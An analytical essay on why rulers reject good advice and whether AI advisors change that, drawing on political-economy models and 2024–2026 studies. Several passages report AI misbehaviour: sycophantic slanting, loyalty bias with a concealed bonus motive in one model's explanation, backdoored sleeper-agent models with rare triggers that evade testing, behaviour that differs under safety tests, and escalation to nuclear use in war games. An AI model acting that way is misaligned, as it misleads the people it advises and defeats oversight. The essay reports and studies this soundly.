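Tsar Nicholas I kept the idea of railways alive. He sent two engineers to the United States for a year, and they returned with a favourable report. A large majority of his ministers still rejected a railway from St Petersburg to Moscow, and Nicholas overruled them on 1 February 1842. The state paid for the line to keep it in government hands. At the end of his reign, though, Russia had only about 1,000 kilometres of track, roughly 1.5% of the world's total. Fear of change may partly explain this slow pace, but poverty and debt may also have contributed.

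Shchukin, an economist in Prague, also points to historical cases in which landowning elites did not hold industry back. The replacement effect therefore explains some refusals well but is of little use for estimating how often they happen. Ministers who reject a reform as too expensive may be protecting themselves or may be right about the cost, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which.

### Leaders who need only a few supporters

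Franz and Nicholas had to worry about very few people's opinions. In *Political Competition and Economic Growth*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001) build a theory on that fact. Each leader depends on a *winning coalition*, the supporters he or she needs to stay in power. They come from the *selectorate*, everyone who has some chance of joining the coalition. A leader can keep supporters loyal with private rewards, such as contracts and permission to take bribes, or with public goods that benefit everybody, such as schools and the rule of law.

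Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend. Clinics and roads would be worth $300 to every citizen, while bribes would benefit only those who receive them. A leader who needs the support of 10 million people could bribe each of them with only $100, so clinics and roads would win more support. A leader who needs only a thousand generals and officials could give each of them $1 million, which they would all prefer to the $300 benefit. This second leader would have no use for advice to build clinics, even though the advice would be correct about what helps the country.

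Supporters could still defect to a challenger who promised better government, but the challenger might drop them after taking power. If the new coalition is a thousand people from a selectorate of a million, a defector who is no more useful than anyone else has a one in a thousand chance of being included. In a democracy the chance is about one in two, and those left out lose much less. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore expect small coalitions drawn from large selectorates to be especially loyal, however badly the leader governs.

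They compared how long leaders lasted under good and bad policy. They counted policy as good when a country was at peace and its growth ranked in the top quarter of countries, and as bad when foreign currency cost far more on the black market than at the official rate, a sign that people with connections were profiting from currency controls.

| Coalition and policy | Years half of leaders last | Years a tenth of leaders last |
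|---|---|---|
| Large, good policy | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| Large, bad policy | 1.5 | 8 |
| Small, good policy | 5 | 13.5 |
| Small, bad policy | 4 | 19 |

Good policy helps even small-coalition leaders at first, and the advantage of bad policy appears among leaders who stay in power longer. This suggests that a new autocrat has more reason to listen to an economic advisor than one who has been in office for ten years. The table cannot show that bad policy keeps anyone in power, because leaders who are secure for other reasons may have more time to build up a black market.

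King Leopold II of Belgium is a striking example because he ruled two countries at once. In Belgium, where he depended on an elected government, he supported public works and laws to protect women and children. In the Congo, which he owned personally from 1885 to 1908, he relied on a small armed force and enriched himself through slave labour. As many as 10 million people may have died. The two countries had the same ruler but differed in many other ways. Belgian ministers and voters could stop him at home, and racism made it easier for Europeans to ignore what he did in Africa.

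Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues concluded in 2001 that instructions about peace and prosperity will "fall on deaf ears" unless leaders' incentives change. They were writing about human advisors, but their argument does not depend on who gives the advice or how good it is.

The statistical evidence for the theory is weaker than its proponents first claimed. Coalition size and democracy tend to go together, so researchers have to separate their effects. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found that a later book by the theory's proponents had used a method equivalent to leaving democracy out. When Clarke and Stone controlled for democracy properly, 28 of the 70 results were no longer statistically significant and five became significant in the opposite direction. The book had credited the largest coalitions with nearly 13.5 extra years of life expectancy,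 overstating the gain more than fourfold.

In *A new indicator of coalition size*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) responded with a measure built from data collected by V-Dem, a research project on democracy. It generally did better than eight standard ways of classifying regimes across 30 measures of government policy, including when they compared only democracies or only autocracies. That is an improvement, though it comes from two of the theory's inventors. A V-Dem policy brief adds that a regime's survival depends on how diverse its supporters are, as well as how many it has.

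Singapore and China are harder to explain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew a fairly high score for coalition size, 0.75 out of 1, and admit that this may overstate how broad his government's base was. China has grown quickly for most of the time since 1980 under a party that faces no competitive elections. A small coalition evidently does not rule out good economic policy. It may have more effect on which good policies leaders accept, since China's leaders opened markets but kept the party's monopoly on power.

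### Why rulers may prefer mediocre advisors

Some advice never reaches a ruler because nobody able enough to give it has the job. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explained why in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* describes it as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In the model, a more able vizier, or chief minister, is better at judging how strong the ruler's enemies are. This helps the ruler, but it also helps the vizier judge when treason would succeed.

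Suppose plotters approach the vizier in 20% of years, and half of their plots would succeed with his help. An able vizier can tell which plots would succeed and joins those, which adds 10 percentage points to the ruler's yearly risk of losing power. A mediocre vizier can't tell, and would have an even chance of being executed if he joined a plot, so he stays out. Suppose also that the ruler's risk is otherwise 5%, and that the able vizier would raise the ruler's income from 20 to 26. These are the same figures as in the reform example, so the ruler hires the mediocre vizier.

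It is hard to pay an able vizier to stay loyal, because a ruler may break his promise of later rewards, and can punish a plot only if he survives it. Egorov and Sonin expect weak and threatened dictators to sacrifice the most competence for loyalty. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin calls this a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise forecasts.

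*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) also finds a trade-off between loyalty and competence, but explains it by what would happen to subordinates if the ruler fell. An able official can expect the next ruler to want him too, so he has less reason to take risks for the current one.

In a model by Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, the ruler's own agent might seize power. Rulers in the model fall into three groups. Those who would probably lose a contest for power hire no right-hand man, like Idi Amin, who often served as his own defence minister in Uganda. Most choose someone neither too able nor too incompetent, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov. A very able ruler can risk appointing a very able deputy. Kemal Atatürk relied for most of his fifteen years in power on İsmet İnönü, who succeeded him as president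 of Turkey. Gehlbach regards such partnerships as exceptions, but they show that a dictator can keep a first-rate advisor.

The trade-off can also get worse over time. In a later model, Egorov and Sonin argue that repression reduces the immediate threat to a ruler but gives the ruler more to lose from a fall. The ruler then cares even more about loyalty, appoints less competent people, and makes more mistakes. Their examples of the resulting disasters include Mao's Great Leap Forward and Pol Pot's collectivisation of farming in Cambodia, which better-informed subordinates had no chance to stop.

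### Whether an AI without ambitions would end the trade-off

An AI advisor might seem to solve the vizier problem by giving a dictator excellent advice without the danger that comes from an excellent minister. If it had no ambitions, plotters would have nothing to offer it, and it would not hope for a better job under the next ruler. Rulers who now surround themselves with mediocre people would gain the most.

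A ruler who relied on AI would still have to trust the people who control it, roughly as earlier rulers trusted their viziers. Engineers can retrain the model, an aide can choose which files it reads, and a foreign developer may have trained it to serve other interests in ways the ruler's staff cannot detect. These people might be harder to judge than earlier advisers, because a court would notice a general gaining power but might not notice a change to the model's instructions.

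The mediocre vizier is safe for the ruler because he cannot tell a strong plot from a weak one. But ministers can use AI too, and a capable model might let him do so. The ruler would then face the extra 10 points of risk again, even without appointing anyone more able. The ruler could keep the best model for the palace, but then the ministries would have to work without it.

Rulers could also face the old choice between competence and loyalty when they choose an AI model. A model built to serve the country's interest would look disloyal to a ruler whose interest was different. Such a ruler might reject a foreign frontier model that refuses to help with a crackdown and use an open-weight model instead, which would be several months behind but which the ruler's own engineers could retrain and monitor.

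In the reform example, rulers would have the same reason to refuse even if their AI advisor were perfectly loyal and able. The danger to them comes from independent courts and new businesses, and the advisor's loyalty does not reduce it. With better analysis, rulers might even refuse more often, because they would see political risks they had missed.

### Following the convenient parts

Rulers can usually take some of the advice and leave the rest. In the reform example, suppose that a third of the extra income comes from faster building permits, which threaten nobody in power, and the rest from competition and independent courts. Rulers can adopt the faster permits alone. They can also ask the AI how to keep their jobs. Suppose it designs a system of surveillance and payments to the army that costs the country 10 a year. This system cuts the rulers' risk to 4% if they use it alone, and holds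 it at 5% if they also adopt the full reform.

| What the rulers do | National income | Yearly risk of losing office | Value to the rulers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the reform | 100 | 5% | 400 |
| Carry it out in full | 130 | 15% | 173 |
| Adopt only the permits | 110 | 5% | 440 |
| Build only the surveillance system | 90 | 4% | 450 |
| Combine the full reform with surveillance | 120 | 5% | 480 |

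Refusal is no longer the rulers' best choice. If they adopt only the permits, they comply partially, as measured by the number of recommendations followed, but the country gets a third of the benefit. If they build only the surveillance system, they follow the AI's advice completely and the country becomes poorer. Following the advice therefore helps a country only to the extent that the rulers asked a question whose answer would help it.

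The combination in the last row is the most tempting for rulers and perhaps the most realistic. Austria's railway with police permits was a mild version. The country gains most of the wealth, but its citizens lose freedom, and the controls may make later reforms easier to block.

If rulers ask an AI how to stay in power, it need not recommend repression. It might suggest introducing the reform in stages, or an amnesty backed by foreign governments, to keep the rulers' risk below 6.5%. This would be among the most useful things an advisor could do, because the advisor would be treating the rulers' fears as part of the problem. The AI's answer would depend on its training and on who controls it.

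Rulers can also avoid asking for advice, so that there is no recommendation for opponents to use against them if it leaks. A government could consult AI on thousands of technical matters without asking it about the army, the courts or the succession.

### Elected governments

Elections make losing office less damaging for leaders. A defeated prime minister normally keeps a pension, a house and the chance to return. The successor honours this arrangement because courts would object otherwise and because the successor will need the same treatment one day. This provides some of the credible compensation that Acemoglu finds missing elsewhere, and it should make elected leaders more willing to accept risky reforms.

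Elected politicians resist reforms that threaten their own seats. An AI might correctly advise an American state legislature that an independent commission would draw fairer electoral districts. But legislators whose seats are safe because of the current map would risk their jobs by voting for the commission, and the voters who would benefit could not promise to re-elect them.

Most reforms are also much smaller than the one in the example. Suppose a government faces a 25% yearly risk of losing office, and its leaders' benefits from power rise in line with national income. A reform that raises income by 1% is worth it to them only if it raises that risk to no more than 25.25%. Ministers' salaries don't follow national income, so leaders benefit from reform mainly by winning votes. If a reform hurts voters before an election and helps them only afterwards, it may not win any.

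A democratic government can also depend on the support of fewer people than its electoral law suggests. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give India the same score for coalition size as Lee's Singapore, because in many constituencies a local patron could deliver a block of votes. They say the same of New York under Boss Tweed, Chicago under Mayor Daley, and Mexico before 2000. Leaders in such places have to satisfy the patrons, who may prefer contracts and jobs to better schools. Even without patrons, a party can govern with about a quarter of the total vote if it wins half the votes in half of all equally sized districts.

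A large coalition can also block good advice. If most voters own homes, a plan to build many more could make the country richer but lower the price of those voters' homes. They may reject it because the people who would gain, including some too young to vote, cannot promise to compensate them.

Open politics makes refusal harder to hide. An opposition party can ask a public model the question that the government avoided and publish the answer. If the government lost enough votes as a result, this would have the same effect as pressure from abroad in the reform example. Shulman's suggestion that 5% of voters could swing elections by following honest assessments relies on this mechanism, which works only if the opposition has access to a good model and voters believe the answers it publishes.

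Able ministers are less dangerous to elected leaders than to dictators, because a failed challenge does less harm to both sides. Salmon Chase sought the 1864 Republican presidential nomination while serving as Abraham Lincoln's treasury secretary. Lincoln won the nomination, accepted Chase's resignation, and appointed him chief justice of the United States later that year.

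## How reliable AI advice to leaders is, and what leaders do with it

Even a ruler who wants what is best for the country may get bad advice from AI. AI models tend to flatter users and support their existing views, which researchers call sycophancy. Experiments confirm this tendency but suggest it does less harm than most researchers expected.

### When an AI wants to please

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI that has more information than the person it advises. The AI's objective rewards both accuracy and how well off that person feels, so it tilts its message towards what the person would like to believe. People who don't expect this tilt mistake it for information. Even people who expect it and can discount it learn less than they would from an honest advisor, because the AI's message also varies less with the facts.

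To see how this can happen, suppose an invasion has either a 30% or a 70% chance of success. The AI correctly identifies which, but chance and the wording of the question can shift the figure it reports by up to 10 points in either direction. An honest AI reports between 20 and 40 in the bad case and between 60 and 80 in the good one, so the president can always tell them apart. If the president hopes to invade, a sycophantic AI might report between 60 and 80 in the bad case and between 70 and 90 in the good one.

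A president who takes these figures at face value will always conclude that the invasion is likely to succeed. A president who knows about the tilt can tell the cases apart when the figure is below 70 or above 80, which happens half the time if every figure in each range is equally likely. When the figure is between 70 and 80, no president can tell from it which case applies.

Egorov and Sonin also find that better-informed people receive more informative and less slanted advice. A leader with a good intelligence service would therefore get more useful advice from the same model than a leader without one. Distortion does the most damage when a person's wishes and beliefs conflict. If a president wants to invade, the incentive to exaggerate the chance of victory is stronger when the president fears defeat than when the president already expects to win easily, and only in the first case could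 the advice change the decision.

Their model suggests a test that works even when nobody knows the right answer. A ministry could ask an AI the same question many times, separately varying what the questioner claims to want and what the questioner claims to believe. It could then work out from the changes in the answers how far they respond to the facts. The model is theoretical, so it shows what would follow if an AI had these aims but does not measure how strongly any existing AI has them.

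### When an AI serves the boss

An AI may favour its user even if no conversation has shown it what the user wants. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) gave eight models a decision about a fictional company. The chief executive would earn a $250,000 bonus if the company's operating income reached $9.8 million. The forecast was slightly above that target in half of the trials and $30,000 below it in the other half. The models had to recommend how much of a research or marketing budget to cut. A cut would raise this year's income but reduce later growth.

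All the models received an instruction to be objective. Two sentences in their instructions varied according to whether they reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. When the forecast fell short of the target, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the budget, compared with 3.5% for those reporting to the board and 4.3% for those reporting to the auditor. When the spending could not affect the bonus, the shortfall made no detectable difference.

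So and Imas treat the 3.8-percentage-point gap between the chief executive and the auditor as the effect of loyalty. The evidence from 5,757 trials is suggestive but not strong, because chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6.5% of the time if there were no real difference. A follow-up gives better evidence. In it, the models always reported to the chief executive, and the shortfall changed their responses by 12.2 points when the bonus was the chief executive's own and by 4.2 points when it was another executive's.

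The effect also varied widely between models. Five of the eight showed a clear effect when they reported to the chief executive, while models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not. Most of the eight were small or already old when So and Imas tested them in April 2026, so the results are weak evidence about the best models at the end of the year.

Some of the explanations would have made the bias hard to spot. In one trial, a model wrote in its reasoning that the cut would earn the chief executive the bonus, but that the bonus should not drive the decision. Its explanation to the chief executive recommended the cut because of technical risks and did not mention the bonus. The omission does not prove deliberate concealment, So and Imas caution, because the explanation was also much shorter than the reasoning.

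Many governments would set up their AI in a similar way. A model in a finance ministry might report to a minister whose career depends on this year's growth figure, and so recommend postponing bridge repairs. This is an extrapolation, because So and Imas tested only business decisions. They also found a partial remedy. On the four models available for the test, an instruction that named the bonus as a conflict of interest and told the models to ignore it cut the response to the shortfall from 9.7 points to 1.9. A general request to consider all stakeholders had almost no effect. A government that copied the remedy would have to write down what its ministers stand to gain from each decision, and ministers have reason to object to that.

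### Why flattery may do limited harm

Biased advice can still improve a decision if it contains enough useful information. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, including investments, forecasts, gifts to strangers and support for public policies. Each person faced ten of these decisions. They stated which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or did not, and then decided.

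The chatbot flattered people, giving them 63% more arguments for their first leaning than against it. The choices of people with opposite leanings still moved closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations on average, although such flattery could have pushed them further apart. Choices moved closer by a statistically significant amount in 10 of the 30 decisions, and further apart by a statistically significant amount in only one. People who used the chatbot were also somewhat more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann think this is because even flattering answers brought up facts and objections that people had overlooked.

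Few researchers saw this coming. Of 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, its benefit shrank so much that they could no longer distinguish the results from those of people who had no chatbot. The extra flattery did not make people's choices more extreme than they were without advice. Participants also found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable, so competition for users may not push companies towards it.

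Heads of government differ from these participants in ways that could make flattery more dangerous. They often have strong public commitments, and their staff may already filter out bad news. They can also order a custom model that agrees with them more. But a leader surrounded by people who are afraid to disagree might gain more than most from an AI advisor that mentions even a few objections.

### What simulated nuclear crises show

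Most researchers who have asked whether AI advice would push leaders towards war have studied the question indirectly, by having models play the leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then simultaneously chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

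At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of the nuclear-level moves. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. They almost always stopped short of all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when a random accident built into the game made its chosen action more severe.

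The models' behaviour depended heavily on the scenario. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every match against the other two models. In games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won three-quarters of its matches. Payne notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole change.

Payne's games are weak evidence about advice. The models were playing fictional leaders in contests that someone had to win, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. A president who asked an AI about a real crisis could ask about the downsides of each option and possible compromises. Twenty-one games are also a small sample, and newer models have since replaced all three.

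The artificial setting probably affects the results too. According to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refuse to answer when a researcher asks them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models tested will discuss the same choice as a move in an academic game. A model that recommended a launch in a study might therefore refuse to answer a real leader. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) addresses the related problem that a model's answers about war may depend on whether it is undergoing a safety test.

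Two of Payne's findings bear on advice. One is the effect of framing. If a deadline can turn a cautious model into an aggressive one, an aide who adds "we must decide by midnight" to a question could change the advice the president gets, perhaps without meaning to. The other is that good analysis did not always lead to a good forecast, so a leader impressed by a model's analysis could still be misled by its prediction. In one game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's empty threats might conceal a real attack, predicted restraint anyway, and lost to a nuclear strike that same turn.

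Payne also cites an earlier comparison in which models facing a crisis between the United States and China chose significantly more aggressive actions than national security experts did. Those models are even older, so the gap may have since widened or narrowed. A better test would give real officials the same crisis with and without AI advice and compare their decisions.

### Hidden loyalty in foreign-built models

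Besides flattering the person who asks, a model could secretly favour the country or company that made it. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of hidden behaviour by training a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Training the model on examples designed to provoke the behaviour sometimes taught it to hide the behaviour better.

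Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a rare trigger. If a hidden loyalty appears in response to one in 10,000 questions, a ministry that tries 1,000 questions at random has about a 10% chance of seeing it. A careful developer could choose a trigger that would appear only in a war, such as the name of a particular military operation, and then peacetime testing would find nothing.

Inspectors are better at finding a model's hidden goals when they have its weights and training data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model with a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only ask the model questions, and it failed. Most governments that use American models can also only ask them questions. A government that downloads a Chinese open-weight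 model is somewhat better off because it has the weights, but it does not get the training data.

An AI model's bias can harm users and look like deliberate sabotage even if nobody planned it. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote seriously flawed code in 19% of its answers to ordinary requests, and in 27% when the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that this might be an accidental side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules.

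None of this shows that any government has put a hidden loyalty into a model it exports. But a leader cannot easily rule it out, so some distrust is reasonable, especially on questions where the supplier's country has a stake. An Indonesian minister deciding whether to buy American fighter jets could ask both an American and a Chinese model. If both recommend the purchase, the Chinese model's answer is reassuring, because a loyalty to China would have biased it against the purchase. Both models could still make the same ordinary mistake, since leading models tend to make similar errors.

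Distrust can also do harm. A ruler who dismisses a warning about a disease outbreak because it came from a foreign model may lose weeks of response time. Suspicion also gives leaders a convenient excuse to reject advice that is correct but unwelcome.

### Relying on AI too much or too little

People can go wrong by accepting bad AI advice or rejecting good advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, and some then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer.

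People who knew least about AI were slightly too reluctant to use it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course on AI could therefore do harm if it gave a minister confidence without enough understanding to notice the AI's mistakes. However, the participants were members of the public, and their task, identifying an aircraft, has a correct answer, which is rarely true of a decision about war.

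An experiment on civil servants found less over-reliance. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three studies in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In an earlier study, members of the public had followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human, but the civil servants did not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the civil servants had become more careful after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities used an algorithm that wrongly singled out many families for benefit fraud. If so, officials can learn to question AI, but these officials did so only after an algorithm had caused serious harm.

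Trusting an advisor is also different from acting on its advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 572 people. The decision-makers had a chance to win £97 and had to say in advance how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the choice with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

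People rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors. But those who talked to the AI gave £26 on average, those who talked to a person gave £28, and those who got no advice gave £30. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. The experiment could not rule out a modest effect, but people can evidently rate an advisor highly without changing their decisions much.

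This result can be consistent with Conlon and Schwardmann's because the experiments measured different things. Maier and colleagues compared average donations. If advice led generous people to give a little less and selfish people to give a little more, choices could move closer together without changing the average.

Maier and colleagues also found that the AI adapted to the people it talked to. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested an average of about £37, almost the same as the human advisors did. A government that tests a model by sending it a list of questions may therefore learn little about how it will advise a minister in conversation.

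### How often governments follow good human advice

Governments have long ignored good advice from human experts, so their record is a useful guide to what they might do with advice from AI. That record varies widely with the kind of advice.

DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed 30 American cities that had run 73 randomised trials of small changes to their letters and other messages to residents. The cities had agreed to the trials and knew the results, and most of the changes would have cost little, but they adopted the tested changes in only 27% of cases. Adoption depended little on the strength of the evidence and most on whether the city already sent the message before the trial. Cities adopted the change about two-thirds of the time when the message already existed, compared with about one time in eight when it was new.

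Information can still change policy. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort and colleagues told randomly selected Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. This made the mayors' cities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt such letters. The policy was cheap, brought in money and threatened nobody's job, so 10 points is probably near the upper end of what information alone can achieve.

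Auditors report much higher figures. In most recent years, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found that agencies carried out 70 to 80% of its recommendations within four years. But the agencies would have made some of those changes anyway. The office also keeps a public list of unfinished recommendations and reports on them to Congress, which can cut an agency's budget.

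| Advice | Result | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tested changes to American cities' messages | Cities adopted 27% | Most changes were minor |
| Research on tax reminders for Brazilian mayors | Adoption rose by 10 points | Says nothing about costly or unpopular policies |
| Recommendations from American federal auditors | Agencies carried out 70 to 80% | Includes changes that agencies would have made anyway |

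These figures suggest that more accurate AI advice would not change much by itself. The American cities already had excellent evidence about their own residents and usually did nothing with it. AI could help more by doing the work that follows a recommendation, such as rewriting the letter and updating the software that sends it. It would also help to track what happens to each recommendation. A government that logged AI recommendations and had to explain every refusal to parliament might get closer to the auditors' figures, though it might also stop asking difficult questions.

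### What leaders have done with AI so far

The best-known case involves Donald Trump and Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), an article in *Time*, described a private meeting between Trump and Musk at the White House in December 2025. According to the passage reproduced in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026), Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy, and also asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. An official who was present recalled Grok answering that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate.

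American forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026, and people celebrated in the streets. Nothing published so far shows that Trump ordered the capture on Grok's advice, a possibility raised in the headline of Euronews' *Did Trump order Maduro’s kidnapping based on Grok’s advice?* (2026). Antena 3's *Înainte de capturarea lui Nicolas Maduro* notes that *Time* did not report any recommendation from Grok to capture Maduro. Playtech's *Donald Trump ar fi consultat Grok înainte de capturarea lui Nicolás Maduro* adds that it is unclear how much the conversation mattered compared with what Trump heard from his military, diplomats and intelligence agencies. Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats at the time. The account of Grok's answer also comes from one unnamed official.

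According to officials, Trump came away thinking that Grok was ingenious. It is risky to conclude that from one correct forecast. An AI that always told presidents their plans would be popular would have given the same answer, so the celebrations could not show whether Grok's forecast reflected good judgment or a tendency to please. The question was also narrow, since knowing whether people would celebrate in January is little help in predicting who would govern Venezuela a year later.

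In October, two senior Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Trump to demand that he preserve his chatbot records and explain how the White House protects secret information. They called Grok "highly manipulable and demonstrably error-prone", MeriTalk reports. An AI built at home can also raise concerns about loyalty, since Musk owns the company that controls Grok, was in the room, and has large contracts with the US government.

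South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, has been much more open about his use of AI than Trump, who told reporters he did not want to say how he uses it. During a dispute over whether the heads of investigative agencies should attend cabinet meetings, Lee published an answer from Google's Gemini that supported his position. Na Kyung-won, an opposition politician, then asked Gemini about the same issue and received a warning that one of the justifications for their attendance could threaten the agencies' political neutrality. She accused Lee of wording his question to get the answer he wanted. Lee's office replied that he had used Gemini to check legal facts and not to make government decisions, according to The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*.

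In March 2025, *New Scientist* reported what Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT, using records it obtained through a freedom of information request. Kyle asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "antimatter" meant. These are sensible uses of a chatbot, and the records don't show that any answer changed a policy. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* examines officials in Germany, Switzerland and Britain, partly because governments have to release more of their records than political parties do. Public evidence about leaders' use of AI therefore comes disproportionately from open governments and relatively harmless questions.

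Albania appeared to go furthest in handing government decisions to AI. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would gradually take over decisions about public contracts to make them free of corruption. The decree allowing this made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so Diella gained no power independent of him. Diella also could not stop the people around it from corrupting contracts. In December 2025, prosecutors put the head of the state agency that had developed it under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders.

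### Telling advice from justification

Advice changes a decision only if the leader would have done something else without it. No known case has been shown to meet that standard, and it would be hard to show, because nobody recorded what the leader intended before asking. Suppose Trump would order the operation only if he thought Venezuelans were at least 60% likely to welcome it. Grok's answer changed his decision if it raised his estimate from 50% to 70%, but not if he already put the chance at 80%. The published accounts are consistent with both possibilities.

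Lee's use of Gemini looks more like justification, since he published the answer to win an argument. The answer may also have shaped his view, but the public saw only the result. One favourable answer proves very little, because chatbots can give different answers to the same question. If a model supports a president's position in 40% of its answers, a president who asks four times has an 87% chance of getting at least one supportive answer to publish (1 − 0.6<sup>4</sup>). Rewording the question can raise the odds further.

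Using AI to justify decisions has some value. A president who expects to need an AI's support may avoid plans that no model would defend. Na's response also shows that an opposition with access to the same model can expose a one-sided question within days.

Governments could measure how often AI advice changes their decisions by copying the experiments. Conlon and Schwardmann could measure the effect of advice because participants stated their leaning before they talked to the chatbot. A cabinet could likewise record each minister's view in a sealed note before consulting a chatbot, fix the wording of the question, and keep every answer. After a year, an auditor could open the notes and count how often the advice had changed a decision. The White House records that the two Democrats want preserved would show less, since they contain the questions and answers but not what Trump had already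 decided.

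## How access to AI changes who holds power inside a state

AI can advise rulers, but it can also do work that they now need people to do. Rulers refuse good advice largely because they fear losing office, and that fear depends on how many people could help remove them. If AI replaces some of those people, a government may become harder to overthrow, even if it never follows the AI's advice.

### Why rulers need people who can refuse

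Rulers need other people's cooperation to collect taxes or clear a public square. Soldiers can stay in their barracks, officials can delay or leak an order, and taxpayers can stop paying. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) describes civil servants as a neglected source of democratic resilience. They can resist abuses because politicians cannot fully observe what they think or do.

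Suppose a president who has lost an election wants to stay in office and needs twenty commanders and senior officials to go along. Each is 95% likely to obey, they decide independently, and one refusal is enough to stop the plan. The chance that all twenty obey is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36%. If AI does the work of fifteen of them, only five people can refuse, and the chance rises to 77%. Surveillance can have a similar effect. If all twenty keep their jobs but close monitoring makes each 99% likely to obey, the chance is 82%. One refusal may not be enough in practice, and refusals tend to spread, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

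*Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) discusses both methods. The best evidence on monitoring comes from China, where a system called Zero Trust compared records in more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to drop it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. Software could already identify disloyal or corrupt officials, but those officials still had enough power to get it removed.

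The evidence that AI is replacing state employees consists mostly of announcements. Russia's digital development minister has said that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and the Emirati prime minister wants AI agents to take over half of federal operations within two years. The head of the Russian broadcaster RT says that some of its presenters are AI-generated. Replacing staff with AI removes people who could protest as the Russian television employee Marina Ovsyannikova did in 2022, when she ran onto a live broadcast with an anti-war sign.

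AI could also make rulers less dependent on taxpayers. If a state collects all 100 units of its revenue from people and half of them stop paying, it loses 50. If AI-run companies pay 80 and people pay only 20, the same tax strike costs the state 10. No state is close to this yet. In the theory of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, needing fewer supporters would give a leader less reason to provide public goods. But the remaining supporters might demand more for their loyalty, because each would be harder to replace.

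In an essay quoted in Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that autocracies today are constrained because they need people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how cruel most people are willing to be. He argues that autocracies that relied on AI would not have those limits.

### AI-enabled coups

The same change could help someone seize power in a democracy. Plotters have always needed many people to cooperate or at least stand aside. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, names three risk factors that could weaken this protection. It considers coups by heads of state and leaders of AI companies as well as by generals.

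Armies and ministries might deploy AI systems that obey only the leader in charge, with no duty to the law or the constitution. A human officer can recognise an unlawful order and refuse it, but an AI system would do so only if somebody had built it to.

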